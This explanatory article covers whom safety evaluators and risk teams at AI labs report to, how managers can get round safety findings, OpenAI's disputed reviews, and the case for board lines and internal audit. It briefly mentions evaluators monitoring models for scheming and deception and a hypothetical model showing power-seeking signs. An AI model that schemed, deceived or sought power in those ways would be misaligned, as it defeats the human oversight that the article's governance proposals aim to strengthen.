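# Who safety evaluators and risk teams report to inside AI labs, and whether a direct line to the board can override management

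## What is a reporting line, and why does it matter who a safety evaluator works for?

AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, employ people to find out whether those models are dangerous. Internal evaluators test whether a model can help somebody make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether it deceives its users, and whether its safeguards work. A risk team then uses the results to judge the risk and recommends whether to release the model, hold it back, add a safeguard, or cap the computing power of the next training run. Labs publish the rules for this process in a safety framework, which covers which risks they test for, what results trigger safeguards, and who decides.

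A reporting line is the formal link between a person or team and whoever directs their work, receives their findings, sets their pay and budget, and can dismiss them. It matters for a safety evaluator because their boss may badly want to release the model. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, the governance researcher Jonas Schuett (2023) points out that the people who build a model often also run its evaluations during training. They have strong reasons to ship quickly and may, consciously or not, play down a worrying result. A pause in development would cost a lab a great deal, so anyone who has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough faces the same pressure, even if everyone acts in good faith.

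Companies in other industries often give the staff who check managers' work a way to report to the board of directors without going through those managers. Knowing how a company is organized and what a reporting line consists of helps explain what that would mean at an AI lab.

### Boards, chief executives and line managers

A company's board of directors is its highest governing body. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the international professional body for people who check companies from the inside, says the board sets direction, decides how much risk the company will accept, delegates the running of the business to management, and oversees the results. The directors can also replace the chief executive, which is the main reason people want direct access to them.

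Boards do much of their work in committees, small groups of directors that each cover one area, such as audit, risk or pay. When internal auditors say they report to "the board", they usually mean the audit committee. The IIA's *Chief Audit Executive’s Guide to Domain III* (2024) warns them not to assume that what they discuss with the committee reaches the full board.

The chief executive is the most senior person responsible for operations and is normally the main channel between management and the board. In some countries the chief executive may also sit on the board or chair it. Below the chief executive, line managers each run part of the operation, which at an AI lab means building or shipping the models that evaluators judge.

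Directors get most of their information from executives. Non-executive directors, who hold no other job in the company, work for it only part-time. Schuett treats this as what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) answers for work that another party (the agent) does and knows far more about. The board is legally responsible for overseeing risk, while executives run the activities that create it and may tell directors what they think directors want to hear.

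### The five parts of a reporting line

A reporting line gives managers five powers over an employee's work. The first is assigning the work, which for a safety evaluator means deciding which models to test, for what, and how early. The second is receiving the findings and deciding who else can read them. The others are setting pay, setting the budget for staff and computing time, and dismissing people. In most jobs one manager holds all or nearly all of these powers, so people have no reason to distinguish between them.

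Internal auditors distinguish between functional and administrative reporting. Under the IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), the chief audit executive, who heads internal audit, reports functionally to the board and administratively to a member of management, preferably the chief executive. Functional reporting means that the board approves the auditors' written mandate, plan of work and budget, receives their findings, and authorises the hiring and removal of their chief. Directors should also meet the chief audit executive without other executives present at least once a year, and the IIA regards quarterly meetings as better practice. Administrative reporting covers daily matters such as office space and expenses. Reporting to the chief executive on these matters also gives the head of audit access to senior managers and enough standing to argue with them.

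Pay does not fit this scheme well. The IIA asks the board only to give senior management its input on the chief auditor's evaluation and pay. Executives who cannot remove an auditor on their own can therefore still decide what the auditor is paid, unless the directors do more than the standard requires.

A split line can also leave the old conflict of interest in place. The IIA gives the example of a chief auditor who reports administratively to the chief financial officer and has to audit the treasury, which that officer also oversees. Even if the board holds the functional line, the IIA counts this among the situations that may impair the auditor's independence. An AI lab has the same problem if a safety evaluator reports administratively to the head of research and has to evaluate a model built by that person's department. The IIA also lists as warning signs managers who press auditors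 to suppress or change findings, managers who restrict access to people and data, and a budget too small for the job.

### Evaluators, risk teams, auditors and outsiders

People tend to use "safety team" for several jobs that differ in what they produce and for whom.

An internal evaluator is a lab employee who tests models or safeguards for dangerous capabilities or behaviour. The evaluator produces measurements, such as how many steps of a simulated break-in a model completed or what share of harmful requests it refused.

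The risk team interprets these measurements. It decides whether a test result means that the lab has crossed a threshold in its safety framework, and it recommends limits or safeguards. One such limit is a compute cap, which restricts how much computing power a training run, a project or a group of AI agents may use. In a small lab, the same few people may run the tests and write the recommendation, which is one reason outsiders confuse the two jobs.

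In corporate governance, internal audit is a function independent of senior management that checks for the board whether risk management works. Elsewhere, Schuett notes, people call any audit "internal" if a company's own staff carry it out, so a lab that tests its own model might say that it has audited the model internally. Schuett also distinguishes internal audit from the risk function. The chief risk officer, the most senior executive responsible for risk, tells the board how large the risks are, while the chief auditor tells it how far it can trust that assessment and might report that the method behind it is flawed. At an AI lab, auditors could sit in on discussions of evaluation results and challenge overly favorable interpretations. They could also interview staff and read documents to find out whether the lab follows its safety framework in practice or only meets its formal requirements.

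An embedded external evaluator works inside a lab and has access to its internal systems, but is employed by another organization. In the leading example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took in six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in October 2026. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in what they publish but cannot veto their findings.

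This arrangement differs from employment by Anthropic in who holds the five powers. METR employs these six people, so it pays them and can dismiss them. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it accepts no compensation for its evaluations, though labs have given it access and tokens, the units in which they meter use of their models. Anthropic also wants its outside evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it for money or operations, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic still controls who gets access, since it chose METR and let it in.

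### The Three Lines Model

The Three Lines Model is risk managers' standard way to sort such roles. A "line" in this model is a layer of responsibility for risk, not a reporting line. The IIA stresses that the lines are roles and need not match the boxes on an organisation chart.

The first line consists of the people who build and deliver the product. They remain responsible for its risks even when others check their work. The second line consists of specialists in risk, compliance or security, who help, monitor and challenge the first line. The third line is internal audit, which gives the board independent assurance about everyone else's work. The board sits above all three lines, and external assurance providers, such as outside auditors, sit outside the company.

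*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) puts an AI company's research leads and product managers in the first line, under whichever executive runs research or product development. The risk team belongs in the second line, under a chief risk officer who reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. Internal audit is the third line and reports to the audit committee. External evaluators embedded in the company fit best among the external assurance providers, even though they work in its offices.

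Internal evaluators are harder to place because their line depends on who their tests are for. A researcher who tests a half-trained model to improve it is doing first-line work, while an evaluator on a separate team who tests the finished model to challenge the people who built it is doing second-line work. The same employee may do both at different times.

Under the model, a direct line to the board gives a risk team only limited independence. The IIA accepts that the heads of risk functions may report directly to the board, and notes that the law requires this at some financial institutions. But it holds that second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines. Risk teams take part in management decisions, so a team that recommends a compute cap cannot then give the board an independent assessment of whether the lab makes such decisions well.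 A lab that wants such an assessment needs an internal audit function or an outsider, even if its risk team reports to the board.

An early version of the model, the "three lines of defense", emerged around the turn of the century and spread widely after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, in which 75% of the respondents who knew the model said that their organisation followed it. But he found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. He also reports old complaints that second-line staff sit too close to the profit-seekers they are supposed to challenge, and that putting several people in charge of a risk leaves nobody really in charge of it.

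The IIA published its latest revision of the Three Lines Model on 8 July 2026, according to its *Statements of Position*. The revision keeps the core structure, according to Mims (2026) in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, a summary for an accounting firm. The risk consultant and commentator Norman Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, objects that the new definition of the second line is so wide that finance departments and production supervisors could arguably qualify. He recalls that IIA leaders told him in 2013 that they meant the model to explain what internal auditors do, not as a design for companies to adopt. It is therefore safest to treat the three lines as a useful vocabulary, and not to take a lab's ability to name all three as proof that any of them works.

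### A fictional lab

Suppose a lab called Larkfield has 2,000 staff. Its board consists of the chief executive and six part-time outside directors. The head of research runs the division that builds the models, and part of their pay is a bonus that depends on the next release.

Larkfield's risk team has 15 people, less than 1% of the staff, and is part of the research division. Evaluators in the same division test each model and pass their results to the team, which writes the risk assessment and recommends limits. The company has no internal audit function.

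The leader of the risk team currently reports to the head of research, who reports to the chief executive, who reports to the board. The head of research holds all five powers over the team. If the risk leader concludes that the next model is too dangerous to release on schedule, the directors will learn of it only if the head of research and the chief executive both pass the message up, and the head of research stands to lose a bonus by doing so.

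In a revised version of the chart, the board sets up a risk committee of three outside directors. The risk leader reports functionally to that committee and administratively to the chief executive. The other 14 members of the team still report to the risk leader.

| Power over the risk team | Larkfield now | Larkfield with a line to the board |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning the work | Head of research | Risk committee approves a yearly plan; the risk leader carries it out |
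| Receiving the findings | Head of research, who decides what goes further | Risk committee and chief executive, at the same time; head of research gets a copy |
| Setting pay | Head of research | Chief executive, after hearing the risk committee |
| Setting the budget | Head of research, out of the research division's money | Risk committee |
| Dismissing the risk leader | Head of research | Chief executive, but only with the risk committee's consent |

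The head of research no longer has any formal power over the team. The chief executive, who may want the release just as much, has gained some. The row on pay follows the IIA's standard, which leaves most of the power over pay with management. The risk team is still in the second line, is still paid by Larkfield, and still depends on the research division for the model, the test results and computing time.

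The redrawn chart also doesn't cover decisions about the training run itself. If the risk leader recommends a compute cap and the head of research refuses it, the risk committee will now hear about the dispute, but the table doesn't give the committee or anyone else the power to settle it.

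## How can managers get round a safety finding without refuting it?

Circumvention means avoiding the effect of a safety finding without showing that it is wrong. If Larkfield's head of research openly refuses a compute cap, everyone involved knows there is a disagreement. Managers who want to avoid that argument can act more quietly, even before the finding exists, by making sure nobody runs the test that would produce it.

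### Seven ways round a finding

Managers can narrow the scope of a test, which is hard to notice from outside. Suppose Larkfield plans to sell its next model with web search and the ability to run code. The evaluators want to test whether that version can help someone make biological weapons. The head of research approves tests only of the chatbot without those tools, and it turns out to be fairly harmless. The report is accurate about the version tested, but customers will use a different one.

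Managers can also cut the time available for testing. The model reaches Larkfield's evaluators two weeks late but the release date doesn't change, so they have one week to do a three-week evaluation. Evaluators often need time to find the prompts and tools that bring out a model's abilities, so a rushed test tends to make a model look safer than it is.

Withholding compute or access has a similar effect. Evaluators with too few chips can't run tests that take the model hours. If they get only the finished version of the model, which refuses dangerous requests, they can't tell what it could do for somebody who got past the refusals.

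Managers can soften a finding as it moves up the hierarchy without anyone telling an outright lie. Suppose an evaluator writes that the model gave a novice working instructions in 6 of 20 attempts. The risk leader summarizes this as "some assistance in a minority of attempts". The head of research tells the chief executive that the results are "broadly in line with earlier models", and the board hears that testing is complete.

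Managers can accept a safety finding but redefine the risk threshold so that the finding no longer blocks deployment. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) contains a typical rule that the company may deploy a model only if its risk score, after safeguards, is "medium" or below. Suppose Larkfield has the same rule and its new model scores "high" because it helps novices. If management then redefines "high" to require help to trained biologists, the same model scores "medium".

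A manager can take a launch out of safety review by reclassifying it. Larkfield's rules require a review of every new model, so a product manager calls a new model an update or a limited preview for a few customers.

The last option is to move or dismiss the evaluator. A former engineer at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleges in a lawsuit that he was fired after repeatedly raising concerns about the safety and bias of its chatbot Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. Giving the evaluator a different job is gentler and has much the same result. The finding stays on file, but the person who understood it best no longer argues for it, and the remaining evaluators may become less willing to raise concerns.

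Directors may notice that somebody has left. But if they read only final reports, they have little chance of spotting a narrow or hurried test, because its report looks like any other pass.

### Why evaluators might go along

Several of these methods need the evaluator to cooperate, or at least stay silent. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, by the economist Jean Tirole (1985), offers a standard explanation of why people whose job is to report on others so often protect them. His model extends the principal-agent problem with a supervisor who watches the agent and reports to the principal. At Larkfield, the board is the principal, the risk leader is the supervisor, and the head of research is the agent.

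If the principal can see every reward that passes between the agent and the supervisor, paying the supervisor a fixed salary removes any reason to lie. In Tirole's model, this changes when the agent can reward the supervisor in ways the principal cannot see or prove. The two can then choose whichever report brings them the most combined, and share the gain.

Suppose the head of research will get a $500,000 bonus for releasing a model, unless the risk leader reports a bad finding. If the board offers the risk leader $100,000 for reporting one, the two are still $400,000 better off between them if the risk leader keeps quiet. If the board raises its offer to $600,000, they gain $100,000 between them by reporting a bad finding, even if they have to make it up. Under either offer, the report that pays them the most is the same whether or not the model is dangerous.

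Tirole concludes that in the extreme version of his model, the supervisor is useless and the principal would not hire one. He adds that this does not hold in general, because if the principal can observe some outcome that depends on the true quality of the work, the supervisor's pay can depend on that outcome too. For example, a factory owner can count the faulty parts that customers send back. A lab's board is in a worse position, because the outcome it most needs to know about may be an accident after release.

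Tirole thinks the hidden rewards are mostly not money. Workers repay a foreman who covers for them by not causing trouble, defence contractors hire the officials they have dealt with, and people who work together come to like and respect each other. Evaluators might get early access to a model, support for a promotion, or a reputation as a colleague who helps products ship. The people involved don't have to plan this or even discuss it. Such understandings form more easily in long relationships, which Tirole gives as one reason organisations rotate staff and pay for outside consultants.

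In Tirole's analysis, supervisors mostly outrank the people they watch. Under Larkfield's original chart, the head of research sets the risk leader's pay and can dismiss them, and so can influence their report without a hidden favour. That makes Larkfield a worse case than Tirole's. Giving those powers to someone else would make the two cases alike, but hidden favours could still distort the report.

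The supervisor may also agree to stop monitoring in return for a favour. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) extend Tirole's model to cover this case in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*. An evaluator who accepts a narrow test plan without complaint does something similar. This is harder to prove than a false report, because there is no test result to compare with the report.

### How much bad news reaches the board

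Even without any bargain, a message can lose its force by passing through many hands. Three people stand between a bad finding and Larkfield's board: the risk leader, the head of research and the chief executive. Suppose each of them passes on a bad finding unchanged with probability 0.8, and each decides independently of the others. The probability that it reaches the board intact is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512,

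or about 51%. Each manager is reliable four times out of five, and yet the board gets the real message only about half the time. With a fourth manager in the chain the figure falls to 41%.

The calculation unrealistically assumes that the three managers decide independently. All three may hold shares in the company, and they answer for the same release date. Each also has a fair idea of what the person above them wants to hear. They will therefore be tempted to get round the same findings.

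A variation on the example shows why that matters. Suppose four findings in five are minor, and each manager passes these on unchanged with probability 0.95. The fifth would delay the release, and for that one the probability is only 0.2. A manager who saw every finding would still pass on 80% of them unchanged. About 69% of all findings would now reach the board unchanged, up from 51%, but fewer than 1% of those that would delay a release would do so (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). The directors would see a steady flow of bad news and might reasonably believe that the system works.

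These probabilities are invented, and nobody has published real ones for an AI lab. A board has to find out whether it hears about the expensive problems, because the total number of problems it hears about doesn't show how good its information is.

### Disputed safety reviews at OpenAI

The fullest public record of such disputes concerns OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, between 2022 and 2024. Much of it comes from the trial of *Musk v. OpenAI* in spring 2026. Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a competitor, accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its charitable mission. The jury sided with OpenAI and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict did not settle whose account of the safety reviews was right, and the judge had warned the lawyers early on that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial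 intelligence", ABC News reported.

OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor at the time, had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models before launch. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified that Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the board had evaluated it. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said the model was not a huge risk in itself, but the company needed to set strong precedents for more powerful ones. The episode was among the concerns that led OpenAI's directors to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, for a few days in November 2023. It suggests that a review process also has to bind any outside company that holds a copy of the model.

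A separate dispute is about whether a launch needed review at all. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Futurism's *Under Threat of Perjury*. Tasha McCauley, a former director, accused Altman of misleading people about whether the GPT-4 Turbo model needed internal review, according to *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*, Slashdot's summary of Business Insider's reporting.

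The Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk's lawyer went further and contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review. Murati's sworn answer is evidence of what Altman told her and of her belief that it was false, but it does not establish what happened to the model afterwards. David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's side paid as an expert witness, said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, but he was giving an opinion on facts he had been asked to assume.

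In court, Altman did not engage with most of the accusations of dishonesty. Gold and Delouya (2026), in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*, report that he mostly asked the lawyer to point him to specific testimony or said he was not aware of the accusations. Tech Brew reports that his lawyers complained in a brief of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations".

If Murati's account is right, this was a simple attempt at reclassification. A senior person tells a colleague that the rules do not apply and cites an authority the colleague may not check with. The obvious safeguard is to require the lawyers to put any exemption in writing and send it to the safety board themselves.

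### The compute promised to the Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later, when about 25 members remained, it disbanded the team.

In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work who said it never received anything close to that share. The company's quarterly budget gave it far less, and managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between budgets. Jan Leike, who led the team with the co-founder Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly when he resigned that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five of Kahn's sources said the problem grew worse after Altman's brief dismissal, in which Sutskever had taken part.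 Another said it had existed from the start.

The promise was also vague. One source said that nobody had told the team whether it meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first with most of the chips arriving in the fourth year. Under the last schedule, OpenAI could have given the team few chips by mid-2024 without breaking its promise. The company did not respond to Kahn's questions. It later wrote in a public letter that it was still upholding the commitment, which it described as covering safety work across the company. Altman repeated this on social media.

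The evidence that the team got much less compute than its members expected is therefore stronger than the evidence that OpenAI broke its word. Superalignment was a research team and did not judge whether models were fit for release, so this is not a case of managers burying a finding. But it does show how managers can hold back safety work through ordinary budget decisions, without having to argue that the work is mistaken. Kahn's sources thought that when Sutskever stopped coming to work, the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over its budget.

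OpenAI said it had folded the team's researchers into its wider research division, Aaron Holmes of The Information reported, though closing the team can look like a way to remove an awkward group. The move could have a benefit, since safety researchers may have more influence on the people building models if they work beside them. But Holmes saw good reason for scepticism, partly because the new structure seemed to put more power directly under Altman. OpenAI also dissolved Campbell's team in 2024. She and her colleagues could look for other jobs in the company, but she saw none that would let her continue the work she wanted to do, and left.

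### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 was its first big chance to apply its new safety framework, which covered catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. According to a Washington Post report reprinted in the Sun Journal, testers squeezed the evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. Three people said that some members of the safety team had felt pressured to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

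A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which ran the tests, agreed that the timing had been tight but said that a week was enough to complete them. The team had anticipated the short schedule, so it held practice runs, booked human evaluators in several cities, and warned the internal advisory group that it would have little time to review the results. In April company leaders had also agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A spokesperson said that the company "didn't cut corners" and promised more time in future.

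Both sides agree that the tests took one week, but they disagree about whether that was enough. The fallback plan is the best evidence in OpenAI's favor, because it gave the company a way to act on a bad result without missing its launch date. Evaluators can also learn a good deal about the final version from an earlier one, if the two are similar and the threshold leaves a margin for error. However, the advisory group had little time to question the results, and a week leaves little time to investigate anything strange. Nobody has shown that the tests missed a catastrophic risk, and the employees who complained had expected the model to pass.

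A mother in Canada who is suing OpenAI over her daughter's death alleges that Altman rushed GPT-4o to market without proper testing, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026). Her case is about how the chatbot responded to a suicidal user, a different danger from those the preparedness team was looking for.

### When managers are right to overrule a finding

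Safety findings can be wrong. Helen Toner, another of the directors who voted to fire Altman, testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry". Elizabeth Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge, took her to mean that there is no clear-cut way to test for safety. If so, a manager who doubts an evaluator's result may be acting in good faith. But reassuring results are uncertain too, and managers with a release date to meet have less reason to question them.

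Suppose Larkfield's evaluators report that the new model helps novices plan a biological attack. The head of research reads the transcripts and finds that the graders gave full marks for facts that appear in any school textbook. If the head of research writes this down and gives the evaluators a chance to answer, that is an honest attempt to refute the finding. The chief executive might instead accept the finding and release the model anyway, because a new filter blocks most of the dangerous answers and the remaining risk seems tolerable. That may be a bad decision, but it doesn't get round the finding if the chief executive gives the reasons openly and the board can see both the finding and the reply.

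Most of the seven methods also have honest uses. Evaluators can't test everything, so somebody has to limit the scope. Chips are scarce, every summary leaves something out, and thresholds need revision as people learn more about the risks. To tell an honest change from an evasive one, it helps to ask when the manager made it and who knew about it. If Larkfield raises its threshold in March, publishes its reasons, and tests a model against the new threshold in June, its evaluators have time to object. The same reasons deserve much less trust if Larkfield raises the threshold in June, a few days after the model has failed.

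## What does a direct line to the board change?

A direct line lets the leader of a risk team take a finding to the directors without asking the managers whose project it threatens. The argument for it has five premises:

1. The board can bind management.
2. The board can act only on what it knows.
3. Managers filter what the board knows.
4. A direct line removes that filter.
5. If the board controls the appointment, pay and removal of the people who use the line, managers can't punish them for it.

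If all five assumptions are true, a serious finding should reach someone who can enforce it, but some of the assumptions are much safer than others.

### Testing the premises

On paper, directors can bind management, since they can give the chief executive instructions and replace one who ignores them, but using that power is harder. Schuett recounts that after OpenAI's directors fired Altman in November 2023, some of them had to resign because of internal criticism and a public outcry. The episode suggests that a board can enforce a decision only if enough employees and investors will tolerate it. Timing is also a problem, because many boards hold formal meetings only about once a quarter, and a lab can go from test results to release in a week.

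Directors can act only on what they know, which they can learn from journalists, outside evaluators and worried employees as well as from managers. They also have to understand what they learn. A part-time director with a background in finance may read that a model completed 14 of 20 steps in a simulated break-in and not know whether to be alarmed.

Bad news can stop at management without anyone hiding it. In 2015 Blue Bell Creameries, a US ice cream maker, had an outbreak of listeria, a dangerous bacterium, that officials linked to three deaths. Managers had received test reports of listeria in some plants, but the board's minutes recorded no discussion of them, according to the American Agricultural Law Association's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*. Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors* points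 out that Blue Bell had no rule requiring managers to regularly send the board key food safety reports.

Some filtering is useful, though, because a lab produces far more test results than a few directors can read. Schuett notes that boards can suffer "assurance fatigue" when several checkers send them uncoordinated reports. A direct line lets the risk leader decide some of what the board sees.

A direct line also removes only the filters above the person who uses it. In the earlier example, three people at Larkfield each had a 0.2 probability of passing on a finding that would delay a release, so fewer than 1% of such findings reached the board. With a direct line, only the risk leader remains in the chain, and the figure rises to 20%. It rises to 90% if the risk leader also feels safe enough to report that share of the findings. Protecting the risk leader without shortening the chain would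 get less than 4% of the findings to the board (0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.036), because the head of research and the chief executive would still stop most of them.

Even the 90% assumes that the risk leader sees every finding, but Larkfield's evaluators still work in the research division under the new chart. If they pass on only one expensive finding in five, the board learns of only 18% of them. Schuett reports a similar criticism of the three lines model, that risk staff may not realise they see only what the people they monitor choose to show them. Larkfield would therefore need to move some of its evaluators as well, or at least let them send raw results straight to the risk team.

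Board control over appointment, pay and removal protects the risk leader better than the rest of the team. Larkfield's risk committee can stop the chief executive from dismissing the leader, but it will hardly notice if one of the other 14 team members gets dull work for a year. Under Larkfield's new chart, the chief executive also still controls pay, so the committee doesn't have all three powers. A direct line to the board doesn't remove the financial incentive that comes with shares, either. An employee who owns part of Larkfield may lose money when a release is delayed, whoever writes their appraisal.

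### The powers behind the line

A direct line to the board does little by itself. The IIA gives chief auditors most of the powers they need to make that line effective, and a lab could give its risk leader the same powers.

The first is a written charter, which the board approves. It sets out what the team may examine, whom it reports to and how it handles disagreements with managers. The IIA warns that without a charter, people may understand the team's authority only informally, or not at all. Larkfield will find it much easier to agree that evaluators may test a model with web search if it settles this before there is a model and a release date to argue about.

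The charter should include a right of access to data, records, staff and premises. The IIA counts it as interference if managers are slow to hand over information or refuse to. Safety evaluators also need access to versions of a model that don't yet refuse dangerous requests.

A protected budget means that the board approves the team's money and hears which work the team can't do unless it gets more. Evaluators also need computing time, and the dispute over OpenAI's Superalignment team is a good reason to state how much they get each quarter.

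Directors should also meet the risk leader regularly without executives in the room. If such meetings happen only in a crisis, asking for one amounts to an accusation. The IIA expects the chief auditor to tell senior management about these conversations unless that would be inappropriate, such as when they concern an executive's misconduct.

The board's consent to dismissal should extend to transfers and reorganisations. Otherwise management can abolish the risk leader's job without formally dismissing anyone.

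Finally, managers must not edit the team's reports. Under the IIA's standards, the chief auditor approves the final text and decides who receives it. But the auditor should normally discuss a disagreement with managers before taking it to the board, so that the board gets accurate facts and the managers' side of the argument.

Outside evaluators need the same protection. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 AI companies and found that none promised to let external evaluators report without interference. Anthropic's later arrangement with METR rules out a veto, which goes further than any of those frameworks did.

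### What happens to the seven ways round a finding

If Larkfield adopted the new chart and all of these powers but changed nothing else, managers could still try each of the seven methods.

| Method | Effect of the direct line | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowing the test | Narrows it | The committee approves the yearly plan, but needs the risk leader to point out what is missing |
| Cutting the time | Leaves it open | The risk leader can report that the test was rushed, but managers still set the release date |
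| Withholding compute or access | Narrows it | The committee protects the budget, but the research division still runs the computers and holds the model |
| Softening the finding | Closes it above the risk leader | The committee gets the original text, though evaluators may have softened it already |
| Redefining the threshold | Leaves it open | The finding reaches the board intact, but no longer counts as a reason to stop |
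| Reclassifying the launch | Leaves it open | The risk team may never receive the model |
| Moving or dismissing the evaluator | Narrows it | The leader has protection, but more junior staff have little |

A direct line to the board works best once a finding has been written down. It helps much less if managers prevent the test or change the rule that would require action on the result. Larkfield's directors could partly address this by requiring board approval for any change to a threshold and any claim that a launch needs no review. This has a partial precedent, since Schuett notes that updates to Anthropic's framework needed the board's approval.

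### Being heard, suspending a release, and vetoing it

A risk leader who can reach the board may still have no power over what happens while the directors make up their minds.

Internal auditors have a right to be heard. If the chief auditor concludes that management has accepted more risk than the organisation's limits allow, and senior managers don't resolve the matter, the IIA requires the auditor to take it to the board. The IIA also says the auditor isn't responsible for resolving the risk. Suppose Larkfield plans to release a model on Monday and the risk committee next meets in three weeks. By the time the risk leader gets a hearing, customers will have had the model for almost three weeks. If the company has published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, it can't take them back.

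A right to suspend would hold up the release until the board decides, so managers who want to launch would have good reason to convene the directors quickly. A false alarm would delay the company and could lose it customers. Larkfield could limit this risk by requiring written reasons and letting a suspension lapse after ten days unless the committee extends it. But with a lapse rule, nervous directors could let the release go ahead by doing nothing.

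A veto stops a release even if the directors disagree, unless they change the rules or replace the person who holds it. That puts a lot of pressure on one employee, who also shares responsibility for every release they allow. If managers persuade that person to allow a release, the directors may never learn that there was a concern. For most disputed releases, a right to suspend therefore looks better than a veto, because it leaves the decision with the board and prevents managers from settling the matter before the board meets.

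Stelling and colleagues found that published frameworks often don't make clear who can make the final decision or veto it. OpenAI's framework set up a Safety Advisory Group to make recommendations but let the company's leaders decide without its participation, so the group wasn't guaranteed a hearing. Anthropic's framework had a Responsible Scaling Officer who approved relevant training and deployment decisions. This is closer to a veto, although the framework didn't make clear whether the officer's role was to make decisions or to challenge them.

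### The case for internal audit

A risk team with a direct line to the board is still reporting on its own work. Schuett therefore argues that labs should also have internal auditors and expects three benefits from them.

Auditors would find weak risk management. They could examine how a lab chooses which dangerous capabilities to test for, and try to predict later test results from earlier ones to learn how far anyone should trust such tests outside the laboratory. The board would also be better informed.

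The third is a trusted contact for whistleblowers. In Schuett's hypothetical example, an engineer thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, but a research lead wants to release it and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. An auditor could take the case to the board without sending sensitive information outside the company. Schuett admits this is not a typical job for auditors.

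Schuett acknowledges that auditors slow things down and annoy people. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would plausibly still have found flaws in its methods, which could have added weeks or months. He replies that haste is expensive too, citing the $100 billion in market value that Alphabet lost after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. That example is rather weak support, because an embarrassing error in a demonstration is very different from the dangers a risk team looks for.

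Senior managers can also influence auditors informally, so Schuett wants outside checks as well. Much depends on the individuals involved, and few people know both auditing and AI. Labs would therefore have to train auditors in AI and AI specialists in auditing.

Schuett concludes that these problems don't outweigh the benefits, and calls internal audit an "obvious first step". His argument relies on practice in other industries, since no leading AI developer seemed to have an internal audit function when he wrote. Stelling and colleagues later gave seven of 12 companies a zero for internal audit, but they scored only what the companies' frameworks promised. Schuett observed elsewhere that big technology companies generally seem to have internal auditors, so a zero for Amazon or Meta may only mean that its framework gives those auditors no stated role in AI risk.

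### Four choices in designing an audit function

Schuett did not settle how a lab would set up such a function. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares the likely benefits and drawbacks of the options.

A lab has to decide whether its auditors will examine the model itself, the systems around it, such as access controls and monitoring, or how people make decisions about it. Audits of the model give the most direct evidence of danger, but they go out of date fastest and need the scarcest experts. Audits of decisions are cheaper, stay useful for longer, and are more likely to reveal that a manager changed a threshold after a bad result. But they can give false comfort. The credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident policies on paper, but failed to patch known weaknesses that hackers exploited in 2017.

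Auditors can judge from organisation charts and written procedures whether the rules make sense, but they need interviews, incident records and internal messages to learn whether anyone follows those rules. At Larkfield, these records and interviews would show that evaluators had one week for a three-week test.

Technical material such as model weights is the most dangerous to share, because a leak could let criminals use the model. Gomez and colleagues suggest using secure rooms, time limits and monitored sessions instead of refusing access. OpenAI used some of these controls when it let Apollo Research, an outside evaluation group, read the internal reasoning of two models to look for signs of scheming.

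A lab can employ its own auditors or hire an outside firm. In-house staff know the company and can work within its security systems, but outsiders may doubt that the lab can audit itself impartially. An outside firm looks more independent, though it knows less about the company and may want to sell it other services. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent in-house chief auditor who brings in outside specialists. They also warn that auditors who come from a lab's safety teams need a cooling-off period, or they may audit controls they helped to design.

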